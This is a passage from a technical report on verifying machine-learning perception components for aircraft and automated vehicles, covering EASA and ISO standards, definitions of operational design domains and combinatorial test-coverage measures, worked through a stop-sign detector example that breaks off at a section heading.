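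One method is principal component analysis, which compresses data with many dimensions into a plot with two or three. An analyst looks for empty areas that might indicate missing data. In its concept paper, EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly, but this is a poor test of representativeness because representative data should contain few examples of rare conditions. A full plot can also hide a gap in a dimension that the compression discarded.

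Galibert and colleagues found that most of the methods did not measure completeness or representativeness directly, and that none could separate the factors that influence these properties. They describe the results as "fuzzy" and say they need rigorous expert analysis. No method was sufficient alone, and the analysis of speech data gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing. Deciding whether data meet EASA's demand for "the necessary level" of completeness therefore still depends on expert judgement.

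### From guidance to aviation rules

In November 2025 EASA proposed the first rules based on this work, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. That section requires data sets to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for their purpose. EASA based the rulemaking on the 2024 concept paper and kept the same approach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the biggest change is a single framework for all aviation sectors. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI function can be and excludes models that keep learning in service.

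The framework still needs links to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other sectors. A second proposal is meant to supply them, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026. The proposal had probably not appeared by early September 2026, because EASA (2026) included NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal when it listed its recent AI work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

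It also includes a draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The 2024 issue remains the latest final version.

The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are jointly developing an industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which they have not yet published. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its AI working group, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material and use cases to follow in June 2027.

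The first version will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment. Aviation engineers assign each airborne function a development assurance level from A, for failures that could cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, which excludes functions whose failure could kill people. It would probably exclude an airborne component as critical as the stop-sign detector.

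The 2025 presentation contains little about verification. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and they derive the requirements on performance and data quality from the system, much as AMLAS gets from missed junctions to a score of 0.90. They also say that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Since every model makes some errors, "correct" must mean that the model meets its requirements, including an error rate, not that every output is right.

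The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a more general approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles, not detailed objectives for test data. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation safety requirements, introduce AI step by step, and treat models fixed before deployment separately from models that learn in service. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), a conference paper comparing the two regulators' policies, finds them complementary but different. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may therefore have to prepare its evidence in two forms, unless both regulators accept ED-324/ARP6983.

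### Standards and law for road vehicles

The main voluntary standards for automated cars give more attention to conditions that nobody thought to list. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise although no part has broken, such as a detector missing a stop sign because the sun is behind the sign. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the car in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones with methods such as long road trials and randomised simulation. The manufacturer then has to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which it chooses itself and turns into a testing target, such as a number of hours without a certain kind of event.

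This addresses a weakness in any count of combinations. The detector's verification team could test all 1,728 combinations in MLR2 without noticing that the list omits snow. A road trial in winter would reveal the omission quickly. But road trials find rare combinations slowly, so a team needs both kinds of evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the safety standards for road vehicles to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, build an assurance argument, and manage the data sets throughout their life cycle. They consider properties of the data such as completeness, representativeness and independence. The specification sets no minimum score or number of images, because those depend on the component's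 role in the vehicle.

UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Philip Koopman, who objected that machine learning does not fit the V-model, led the drafting. Much of the standard lists topics that the safety case has to address, including the ODD and the data for machine learning, but it does not prescribe specific tests or pass marks. An assessor independent of the developers has to check the safety case, but can work for the same company.

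Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle to document why the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD. An approval authority, usually with a technical service, examines the documents, audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. This duty is similar to preparing a safety case, though the regulation does not always use that vocabulary. A draft UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party agreed in January 2026, explicitly requires manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

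A note in the EU regulation also gives the clearest number in any of these texts. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a vehicle on the market, and allows the manufacturer to justify another measure. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in 300 million miles. The figure applies to the whole vehicle, so to set a limit for the stop-sign detector, engineers would have to decide what share of the risk can come from missed signs and estimate how often a missed sign leads to a fatal crash.

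In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The stop-sign example in AMLAS starts from the same comparison with human drivers.

### How the requirements compare

| | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 |
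|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Voluntary | Binding |
| Must tests cover every combination? | Pairs of parameters for performance; whole ODD for stability | No; ISO 21448 also requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios | No; a minimum set of traffic scenarios, plus others relevant to the ODD |
| Must data be representative? | Yes, and complete to the "necessary level" | ISO/PAS 8800 includes representativeness among the properties of data | Scenarios must be relevant to the ODD |
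| Who or what must be independent? | The test data; quality assurance, to the required level | Under UL 4600, the assessor | The approval authority |
| Numerical threshold | None; the applicant sets it | None; the manufacturer sets it | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, for the whole vehicle |

EASA's rule about pairs is the easiest to check. Given the detector's six dimensions and a labelled test set, a reviewer could find any missing pairs in minutes. But a single image of heavy rain in the dark is enough to cover that pair, and the detector could pass or fail on that image by luck.

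Independent test data and independent assessors also serve different purposes. Testing on separate data keeps the score from being inflated by data used in development, while an independent assessor can find a poor argument, such as a claim that results in light fog also hold in heavy fog. A manufacturer could meet EASA's rule on data and still have nobody outside the development team question the choice of the six dimensions. It would be sensible to require both separate test data and an independent assessor for the stop-sign detector.

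No aviation or automotive text establishes that 95% of frames, or a mean average precision of 0.90, is good enough, so the manufacturer has to justify those figures to whoever approves the car.

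## Dividing the operating environment into conditions

EASA's rule about pairs can be applied only after someone has listed the conditions. Rain can fall at any rate, the sun can be at any height, and no two branches cover a sign in the same way, so the verification team has to define the conditions itself. To count coverage, it has to choose a limited number of dimensions of variability, divide each into conditions, rule out combinations that cannot occur, and label every test image. A mistake in any of these steps distorts the coverage figure.

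### Finding the dimensions

The list of conditions usually starts from the operational design domain (ODD). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in the vocabulary standard ISO 34501, where operating conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The ODD describes the conditions in which a system is intended to operate. A manufacturer can therefore include heavy rain in the ODD of a detector that fails in heavy rain, and only testing will reveal the problem.

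*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters limit one another. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn.

For road vehicles, ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy with three main groups: scenery, which stays in place; environmental conditions, which include weather and light; and dynamic elements, which include other road users and the vehicle itself. Checking the chosen dimensions against these groups is a quick way to find omissions. In the stop-sign example, none of the six dimensions describes the car's own motion, although speed blurs the image.

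The six-layer model divides a traffic scene more finely, into the road and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Wiesbrock (2026) simplifies the model for railways in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. When considering the layer of temporary changes, the detector's team might think of stop signs on portable stands at roadworks.

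Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) apply it to a self-parking car. They draw a graph of the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and note which parts of the environment each ability depends on. Then they break a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, into a chain of events and attach operating conditions to each event. Detection depends on weather, lighting, sun angle, speed and the shape of the road. For braking, they add wet, snowy and sandy surfaces. This helps separate the conditions that affect the model from those that affect the rest of the car, though some affect both. A wet road, for example, affects braking and also reflects light into the camera.

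A team can also follow the light from its source to the detector. The sun or the headlights illuminate the sign, whose surface may be faded or covered in frost. The light then passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens, and the camera sets an exposure and compresses the image. Following this path brings up dirt on the lens, water on the windscreen and overexposure, none of which MLR2 includes. Domain experts can add local knowledge, such as which junctions face the setting sun. The team can also find conditions the experts did not mention in recorded drives, repair logs and reports of near misses.

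The team also needs to leave some attributes out, because each extra one multiplies the number of combinations. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a York study of lane detection, keeps road surface quality and suggests that air temperature may be irrelevant. It recommends that teams tag and document each excluded attribute so that a reviewer can check the decision. Temperature, for example, does not change how a lane marking looks, but a reviewer might question its exclusion because a hot image sensor produces more noise.

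### Ranges, constraints and labels

Each dimension then needs conditions with no gaps or overlaps between them. In MLR2, the conditions for obscuration are none, 10% and 50%, so a sign that is 30% covered fits none of them. Ranges such as "up to 5%", "5% to 30%" and "over 30%" would solve this.

The limits should suit the component. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance align theirs with an industry best-practice guide and divide fog at visibilities of 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 metres. The first two are a mile and half a mile, which are natural limits for a weather report. The stop-sign detector has to work at 80 metres. In a common approximation from atmospheric optics, the share of an object's contrast that remains at distance $d$ is

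$$C = e^{-3d/V},$$

where $V$ is the visibility. At 80 metres, a visibility of 244 metres leaves about 37% of the contrast and a visibility of 60 metres leaves about 2%. One class of fog therefore contains both easy and nearly impossible images. Limits at about 350, 170 and 100 metres, where the contrast of a sign at 80 metres falls to 50%, 25% and 10%, would suit this detector better.

Constraints remove combinations that cannot occur. Whether a combination can occur depends on the exact definitions of its conditions. If "glare" means only glare from the sun, it cannot occur in the dark, but if it includes glare from oncoming headlights, it can. Constraints should not remove combinations that are merely rare, because a combination that the team has excluded no longer shows up as a gap in the tests.

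Finally, every test image needs a label for each dimension. In simulation, the tester sets the rainfall, so its value is already known, but on the road someone has to measure the rain or judge it from the image. Werner and colleagues point out that an image captures the weather only indirectly, so the team may have to record such parameters separately while collecting the data. They also add a column to the ODD table for the sensor that supplies each parameter, which helps to trace errors caused by the sensor.

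### The uniformity hypothesis

Under the uniformity hypothesis, testers of conventional software can stop dividing a class when any two test cases from it are equally suitable for detecting a given error. This rule does not carry over directly to a trained model, which may find a sign in one foggy image and miss it in another that looks almost the same. Wiesbrock therefore restates the hypothesis for machine learning so that division continues until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class.

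A fixed model either detects the sign in an image or does not, so a single image has no failure rate. In practice, the hypothesis has to mean that the model does not fail much more often on any recognisable group of images within the class than on the rest.

Suppose the team defines heavy rain as more than 7.7 millimetres an hour, the limit Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use. The team has 1,000 frames of heavy rain, each showing a stop sign within 80 metres, and the detector finds the sign in 955 of them, or 95.5%, just above the 95% in SR1. The team then splits the class at 25 millimetres an hour.

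| Rainfall | Frames | Misses | Signs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 to 25 mm/h | 900 | 18 | 98% |
| Over 25 mm/h | 100 | 27 | 73% |
| All heavy rain | 1,000 | 45 | 95.5% |

The detector misses more than a quarter of the signs in the heaviest rain, but the combined score doesn't show this because only a tenth of the frames have such rain. If a requirement allows a 5% miss rate in a class, the detector could miss every case in a group that makes up 5% of the class, and the class could still pass.

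To test whether the failure rate is uniform within a class, the team splits the class by a feature that might matter and compares the rates. If the rate were 4.5% throughout heavy rain, 100 frames would contain four or five misses on average, and 27 misses would almost never occur by chance. But this calculation is valid only for independent frames, and neighbouring video frames are correlated. If all 100 frames came from one drive, something specific to that drive, such as a dirty windscreen, could have caused the extra misses.

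Comparing whole drives is safer. Suppose the frames came from 40 drives, four of them in the heaviest rain. There are 91,390 ways to choose four drives out of 40. If fewer than 1% of these choices produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, the class is probably not uniform. The team should choose the split before it sees the results, because if it tries enough splits it will find a large gap by chance.

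Splitting a class can reveal that it is not uniform, but finding no difference, even after many splits, does not prove uniformity. The detector might perform equally well at every rainfall rate and still fail whenever drops collect in front of the lens. Wiesbrock admits that it is hardly possible to find a truly uniform division systematically, and recommends modelling the ODD as finely as is feasible, since any approximation is better than none.

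Finer divisions are not always better for a fixed set of images, though. Splitting every condition in MLR2 in two would increase the number of combinations from 1,728 to 110,592, so 10,000 images would leave more than nine-tenths of them empty. It is more practical to split a condition where failure rates differ within it, and to merge neighbouring conditions where a large sample shows no difference between them.

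### Writing the ODD so that a machine can check it

An ODD written in prose is hard to connect to testing software. Skoglund and colleagues translated the taxonomy of ISO 34503 into Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template contains the permitted attributes and ranges, and an engineer fills it in for a particular vehicle. Their example template allows speed limits up to 30. When they entered 31, the software rejected the file and identified the line with the broken rule. The direction of travel has no default value, so the engineer has to specify it.

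This is a proof of concept for the file format and includes no vehicle tests. Skoglund and colleagues judge that it only partly meets their own criteria for readability and traceability. Pkl has no built-in version history, and their code does not refer directly to the taxonomy, so someone has to make sure that each parameter means the same in the code as in the taxonomy.

For the stop-sign detector, a similar file could define the conditions in MLR2. A program could then check that every image has one valid label for each condition and flag combinations of labels that break a constraint, such as sun glare at night. Safety-relevant attributes are better without default values. If "no damage" were the default, an image that nobody had checked for damage would count as a test of an undamaged sign.

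### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

When experts cannot describe how the parameters interact, a team can try to derive the boundary of the ODD from recorded operation. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded state is a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around every point $i$ they place a function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions as

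$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

so that a condition $x$ scores highly if it is close to one recorded point or fairly close to several. Conditions that score above a threshold count as inside the ODD.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic shapes and on an aircraft collision avoidance system whose correct ODD they already knew. The system's vertical part supplied 622,110 recorded points and its horizontal part 385,925. At every threshold, more than 99% of the samples that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with thresholds calibrated to exclude no more than 10% of valid conditions, it recognised only 59% of the valid samples for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% limit applies only to conditions distributed like the recordings, which contained no points from large parts of the known ODD.

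The method is still better than drawing the smallest convex boundary around the data, because that boundary also encloses regions with no data. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the ODD and tested points within it. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of these points, while their method accepted 4%. When they also gave the method recorded points from the region as examples to exclude, it accepted about 0.6%.

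They stress that the result shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. An unsafe condition that occurs often in the recordings is included in the ODD. If a team derives the stop-sign detector's ODD from its own test images, the images will also appear to cover the ODD almost completely, no matter which conditions they lack. The data that define the ODD should therefore come from a separate source, such as a fleet of ordinary cars with cameras and weather sensors.

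Data can also be used to adjust limits that experts have set. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran simulations of the parking system and used decision trees to learn which conditions should be inside the ODD. Their published rules need checking by hand because they can conflict. For one combination of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another includes speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain value is no higher than 1.84. The two rules therefore give opposite results for a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather.

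### Building up from small sub-domains

A team can start with a small, simple part of the ODD and add others, instead of dividing a large ODD from the top. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call such a part a micro-ODD. They tested a simulated shunting locomotive at the Munich North yard on a single manoeuvre, driving from track 155 to track 112 and stopping there. The weather was always sunny, and the time was between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four micro-ODDs, starting a new one wherever the signals or the track layout introduced something new.

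They also replaced the usual list of obstacles, such as animals and people, with plain cubes, because a list of named objects is never complete and the locomotive only needs to detect whether something is in the way. The cubes had sides of 0.5 to 3 metres, in half-metre steps. The six cube sizes and one case without a cube made seven tests for each of eight scenario variations, or 56 runs.

The locomotive's software generally detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, but it detected cubes near that size unreliably and missed larger ones. Schäfer and Cichon trace this to the default settings of the algorithm that groups laser measurements into objects. A team that tested only the smallest cube, assuming small objects are hardest to see, would have missed the fault. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its digital map described the curves too coarsely. On an empty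 track, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

Faults like these are easier to diagnose when weather and light stay the same. But the obstacle detection contained no trained model, so the experiment gives little evidence of how evenly a neural network would perform within a micro-ODD. The cubes also differ only in size and position. A bicycle or a thin pole reflects far fewer laser pulses than a solid cube of the same height. For the stop-sign detector, the equivalent would be to cover part of the sign with plain patches of different sizes instead of listing branches, vans and posters, and then to check some real branches too.

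The York case study uses a similar structure. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach performance requirements to a "partial operational domain", such as a sunny highway, and vary the domain's attributes until the partial domains together cover the ODD. For the first domain in their lane-detection example, they derive a minimum recall of 0.910 and a minimum precision of 0.995. They leave the detailed specification of the domains to later work.

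Merging partial domains attribute by attribute can produce a domain that appears to include conditions none of them covered. For example, if one partial domain covers dry nights and another covers rainy days, the merged domain lists dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, and so appears to include rainy nights.

### Dimensions that nobody listed

How to treat an unlisted dimension depends on how the ODD is interpreted. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only what it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. Werner and colleagues, following ISO 34503, assume that an unlisted dimension has no effect on the system, but say that this assumption must be validated.

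MLR2 does not mention snow. Under a restrictive reading, the car must not drive in snow. Under a permissive reading, it may drive in snow even though nobody has tested it in those conditions. Under the third reading, the team has claimed that snow makes no difference. The team has to state in the safety case which reading applies. If it is the restrictive one, the car also needs a way to detect snow and hand over control or stop.

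Paterson and colleagues say that assuring the ODD's completeness is still a subject of research, so nobody can yet promise a complete list. The team can make omissions less likely by having several people independently draw up lists from taxonomies, hazard analysis, sensor physics and field data, and then comparing them. If each list still contains items missing from the others, the team should keep looking. The team can also test some exclusions directly, for instance by recording the same signs with a cold camera and a hot one.

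### Wrong labels and missing scales

Label errors distort results most in rare conditions. Suppose ten out of 10,000 test images show heavy fog at night, and labellers identify all ten correctly but also put 1% of the other images in this category by mistake. The category now holds about 110 images, of which about 100 show something else. If the detector finds the sign in half of the real ones and in 98% of the others, it will score about 94%, although its true score in heavy fog at night is 50%. The coverage count will also be about 11 times the true number.

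Rare conditions contain few images, so a second person can check the label on every one. For common conditions, a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. Paterson and colleagues want data requirements to set acceptable limits on variation in labelling, and suggest staff training where labels depend on judgement. Two people who agree can still both be wrong, especially if they judge fog by whether they can see the sign. A visibility sensor on the recording car would avoid that bias. Data-derived ODDs do not remove the problem, because Christensen and colleagues have not evaluated how their method performs on mislabelled samples.

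Some features, such as "minor" and "severe" damage to a sign, have no natural scale. The percentage of the sign that is damaged can mislead, since a sticker over the word STOP may matter more than a larger one at the edge. The team can replace such a feature with something measurable, such as the share of the lettering that remains visible. If that isn't possible, it can give labellers a set of reference photographs and report how often they agree. If two labellers disagree on a third of the images, the boundary between minor and severe damage is too vague to support a separate claim about each.

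Inputs to a language model are even harder to divide into conditions. The team can sort free text by language, length or subject, but there is no agreed list of conditions, and no equivalent of sensor physics to show which features of a sentence affect the output. Two requests with the same meaning may produce different answers. One solution is to restrict the input, for example to standard air traffic control phrases, whose vocabulary engineers can list. For unrestricted text, the team can group messages from real use, but would find it hard to defend a claim that those groups cover everything a user might write.

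### Searching for groups of failures

A team can also find new conditions by examining the model's failures. In slice discovery, software turns each test input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together, then looks for clusters in which the model fails unusually often. A person examines each cluster and tries to name what its inputs have in common. For the stop-sign detector, a cluster might contain wet signs lit from behind, a combination that appears in no taxonomy. The method also works on text.

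Some clusters will look bad by chance. If the detector fails on 5% of images everywhere and the software forms 200 clusters of 50 images, about two of them will have a failure rate of 14% or more. The team therefore has to collect new images of the suspected kind and test again. The search also misses problems with conditions that are absent from the data, such as snow.

If new images confirm a problem and someone can name what the failing images have in common, the team can add that feature to the ODD as a condition and label the other images for it. If nobody can name it, labellers can't label for it, but the cluster of failing images still belongs in the verification results, with its failure rate and some sample images.

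## Measuring coverage of conditions and their combinations

Once every test image has a label for each dimension of variability, a program can count the conditions and combinations in the test set. The measured coverage depends on which of these it counts. A full combination, or cell, has one condition from every dimension. Four well-chosen images can include every condition in MLR2, but they fill only 4 of its 1,728 cells.

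### From single conditions to full cells

The usual counts are all versions of one measure, t-way coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|},$$

where $U_t$ is the set of all combinations of conditions from $t$ different dimensions that can occur, and $D_t$ contains those that appear in the data set $D$. With $t = 1$ the formula gives the coverage of single conditions, and with $t = 2$ it gives pairwise coverage. When $t$ equals the number of dimensions, it gives the share of cells that contain at least one image.

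To find the size of $U_t$ when nothing is excluded, take each group of $t$ dimensions, multiply their numbers of conditions $v_i$, and add up the products:

$$|U_t| = \sum_{|S|=t}\ \prod_{i \in S} v_i.$$

The stop-sign detector has six dimensions. Rain, fog and glare have four conditions each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each. Of the 15 pairs of dimensions, three have 16 combinations of conditions each, nine have 12 and three have 9, for a total of 183 combinations.

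| Conditions taken together | Possible combinations | Combinations in one image | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 183 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 847 | 20 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,196 | 15 | 192 |
| 5 | 3,024 | 6 | 576 |
| 6 (full cells) | 1,728 | 1 | 1,728 |

The group of dimensions with the most combinations determines the last column. Rain and fog have 16 combinations, and an image can show only one of them, so full pairwise coverage needs at least 16 images. Rain, fog and glare have 64 combinations, so three-way coverage needs at least 64. A real test set may need a few more, because the same images also have to cover every combination in the other groups.

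Sixteen images contain at most 320 of the 847 three-way combinations of condition values, and less than 1% of the 1,728 full combinations. If a team reports "100% coverage" without saying what it counted, it could mean 4 images, which is enough to include every single value, or 1,728, which is enough to include every full combination.

Paterson and colleagues record the conditions of each image as a row of ticks, with one column for each condition. The only gap they describe is in a single condition: too few images have high rain. But their data requirement DR5 calls for every viable combination of conditions, which means counting the combinations that have at least one image. The same rows are enough for that count, since a program can read each row as a combination instead of adding up the columns.

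Some measures mix several counts. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing automated driving in simulation, combines single and pairwise coverage as

$$\text{Cov} = \alpha \sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}},$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. It includes pairs because driving failures often arise when a particular behaviour meets a particular context. A single score is convenient for choosing the next test, but it is a poor figure for a safety case. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a test set that has every single condition and only 40% of the pairs would score 70%, and so would one with 70% of each.

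### What an exclusion does to the figure

Combinations that cannot occur do not belong in $U_t$. If the team rules out sun glare in the dark, it excludes three pairs, one for each glare angle combined with darkness. Each pair occurs in 144 cells, so the exclusion removes 432 cells and leaves 1,296.

Excluding glare in the dark also raises the reported coverage without any new tests. A test set that fills 648 cells, none of them with glare in the dark, covers 37.5% of the original cells and 50% of the remaining ones. The same exclusion removes only 3 of the 183 pairs in the pairwise count, so a reviewer who saw only the pairwise figures could easily miss that a quarter of the cells had been excluded.

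The exclusion is wrong if glare includes headlamp glare, which the table behind MLR2 does not specify. In that case, the 432 excluded cells describe ordinary night driving with oncoming traffic. They make up three-quarters of all the dark cells, and the team would never see them in its list of gaps. Even if glare means only sun glare, the exclusion holds only if "dark" means night, because a car leaving a tunnel towards a low sun has dark surroundings and sun glare in the same frame.

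Each exclusion needs its own evidence because exclusions rest on different kinds of reason. Some follow from definitions. If "dark" means that the sun is below the horizon, sun glare cannot occur in the dark, and the team has to show that the labellers used the same definition. Others, such as an exclusion of glare in heavy fog, depend on physics and need a calculation or a measurement. Excluding a combination as harmless depends on how the model and the rest of the car behave in it, which the tests are supposed to determine.

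Exclusions can jointly remove a combination of conditions that nobody meant to remove. For example, a team might rule out glare in high rain, because clouds hide the sun, and also rule out bright light without glare. Each rule might look reasonable on its own, but together they exclude high rain in bright light, which neither rule mentions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) describes software that checks whether each combination can still be part of some permitted cell. The verification log should list the combinations lost in this way.

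A team can test its exclusions with little effort by checking them against every drive it has recorded, including drives it does not use for verification. One correctly labelled image of an excluded combination refutes that exclusion.

### The case for testing small combinations

Full coverage quickly becomes impossible as dimensions are added. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 dimensions with three conditions each, which give about 3.5 billion cells but only 1,710 pairs of conditions. (They give 10,260 triples, but 1,140 groups of three dimensions with 27 combinations each make 30,780.) If failures came only from combinations of a few conditions, a team would not need to cover every cell.

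There is good evidence that combinations of relatively few conditions cause most failures in conventional software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined records of software failures and found this pattern, as earlier studies had. NIST, the US standards institute, has collected the results for several kinds of software. One or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

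The collection covers medical devices, a web browser, a server, a NASA database and an aircraft collision avoidance system. NIST notes that the errors occurred naturally in all of these except the collision avoidance system, where researchers planted them.

Suppose a program crashes whenever its log is full and its clock changes to summer time. Any test with both conditions exposes the fault, whatever the other settings are. If no fault needs more than $t$ conditions, a $t$-way test set, which includes every combination of $t$ conditions, exposes every fault. Kuhn and colleagues limit this conclusion to variables with a small set of discrete values and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events.

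For the detector, six-way coverage, the upper end of NIST's range, needs as many images as full coverage because there are only six dimensions. Four-way coverage needs at least 192 images, about a ninth of the number of cells.

### Projection coverage

Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea for machine learning in 2018. Their measure, k-projection coverage, asks for more images of the combinations that matter more. Experts give each condition a whole-number weight, and the weight $w(c)$ of a combination $c$ is normally the product of the weights of its conditions. With $n(c)$ as the number of images that contain the combination,

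$$\text{cov}_k(D) = \frac{\sum_c \min\bigl(n(c),\,w(c)\bigr)}{\sum_c w(c)},$$

where the sums run over all possible combinations of $k$ conditions. If high fog and severe damage each have weight 3 and everything else has weight 1, the pair of high fog with severe damage needs nine images. High fog with minor damage needs three, and low fog with minor damage needs one. Because the formula caps the count at the weight, another thousand images of clear weather add nothing. With all weights set to 1, the measure is the same as t-way coverage.

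Cheng and colleagues showed how a team could reach full coverage of pairs, using six driving conditions: the weather, the curve of the road, the number of lanes, the car's own lane, whether there were vehicles ahead, and whether there were oncoming vehicles. Taking one value from each of two conditions gives 70 pairs, one of which is impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a single-lane road. They began with five randomly chosen images. Their software repeatedly looked for the scene that would add the most new pairs, and the driving simulator Carla produced an image of it. After six new images, the set of 11 contained all 69 possible pairs.

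This example shows that a computer can find and fill gaps with little effort. It doesn't show that the 11 images would reveal a weak detector, because it includes no test results. The weights also come from expert opinion rather than measured failure rates. Wiesbrock objects more broadly that combinatorial methods ignore how often conditions occur on the road.

### Comparing one data set with another

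A different measure avoids the problem of deciding which combinations are possible. Lanus and colleagues compare two data sets directly, using what they call set difference combinatorial coverage. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) writes it as

$$SDCC_t(B, A) = \frac{|B_t \setminus A_t|}{|B_t|},$$

which is the share of the combinations in data set $B$ that are missing from data set $A$. For example, if the verification data contain 160 pairs of conditions and the training data lack 8 of these, the result is 5%. A result of zero would mean that the verification data contain no pair the detector had not already met in training.

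The order of the two sets matters. With the training data as $B$ and the verification data as $A$, the formula gives the share of trained pairs that the team never tests. For the safety case, the most useful comparison may be between the verification data and drives recorded by ordinary cars. Any pair that appears in these drives but not in the verification data certainly occurs on the road, so the team cannot dismiss the gap by arguing that the pair should be excluded. But a pair missing from both sets does not affect the result, so the team has to use this comparison alongside t-way coverage.

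### Whether trained models fail the same way

T-way testing suits faults in conventional software because the same combination of conditions triggers them every time. A trained model, however, might miss only 20% of the signs in dense fog at night. A test with a single image of that pair of conditions would then have an 80% chance of passing, and the team would mark the pair as covered without finding the problem.

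Trained models may also fail when many small effects combine. Suppose the detector needs a sign to keep at least 10% of its normal contrast. Fog and glare each leave 50% of the contrast, rain and dim light each leave 60%, and the effects multiply. Any two of these conditions leave at least 25%, and any three leave at least 15%, so the detector finds the sign. All four together leave 9%, and it misses the sign. A test set with full three-way coverage may contain no image with all four conditions. In ordinary software, a programmer would have to write a rule with four conditions to produce such a fault, but the detector can fail this way without one.

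Measurements on trained models give only indirect support for t-way testing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports a finding by Lanus and colleagues that a data set with greater coverage led to a better-performing model, which is a good reason to collect varied training data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* is closer to verification because it concerns how well coverage measures anticipate a model's classification errors. According to its title, metric learning, a technique that places similar inputs close together, improves these measures. Neither result shows how many conditions it takes to cause a failure, which is what Kuhn and colleagues asked about software.

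The team can investigate this for its own detector in simulation, where it controls every condition. Whenever the detector misses a sign, the team can reset one condition at a time to its easiest value to see which conditions the failure depends on. Pairwise coverage is a reasonable basis for planning further tests of that detector if nearly all failures depend on only one or two conditions, but not if many depend on four. Retraining might change the result, so the team would have to repeat the exercise for each new model.

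### The VerticalCAS study

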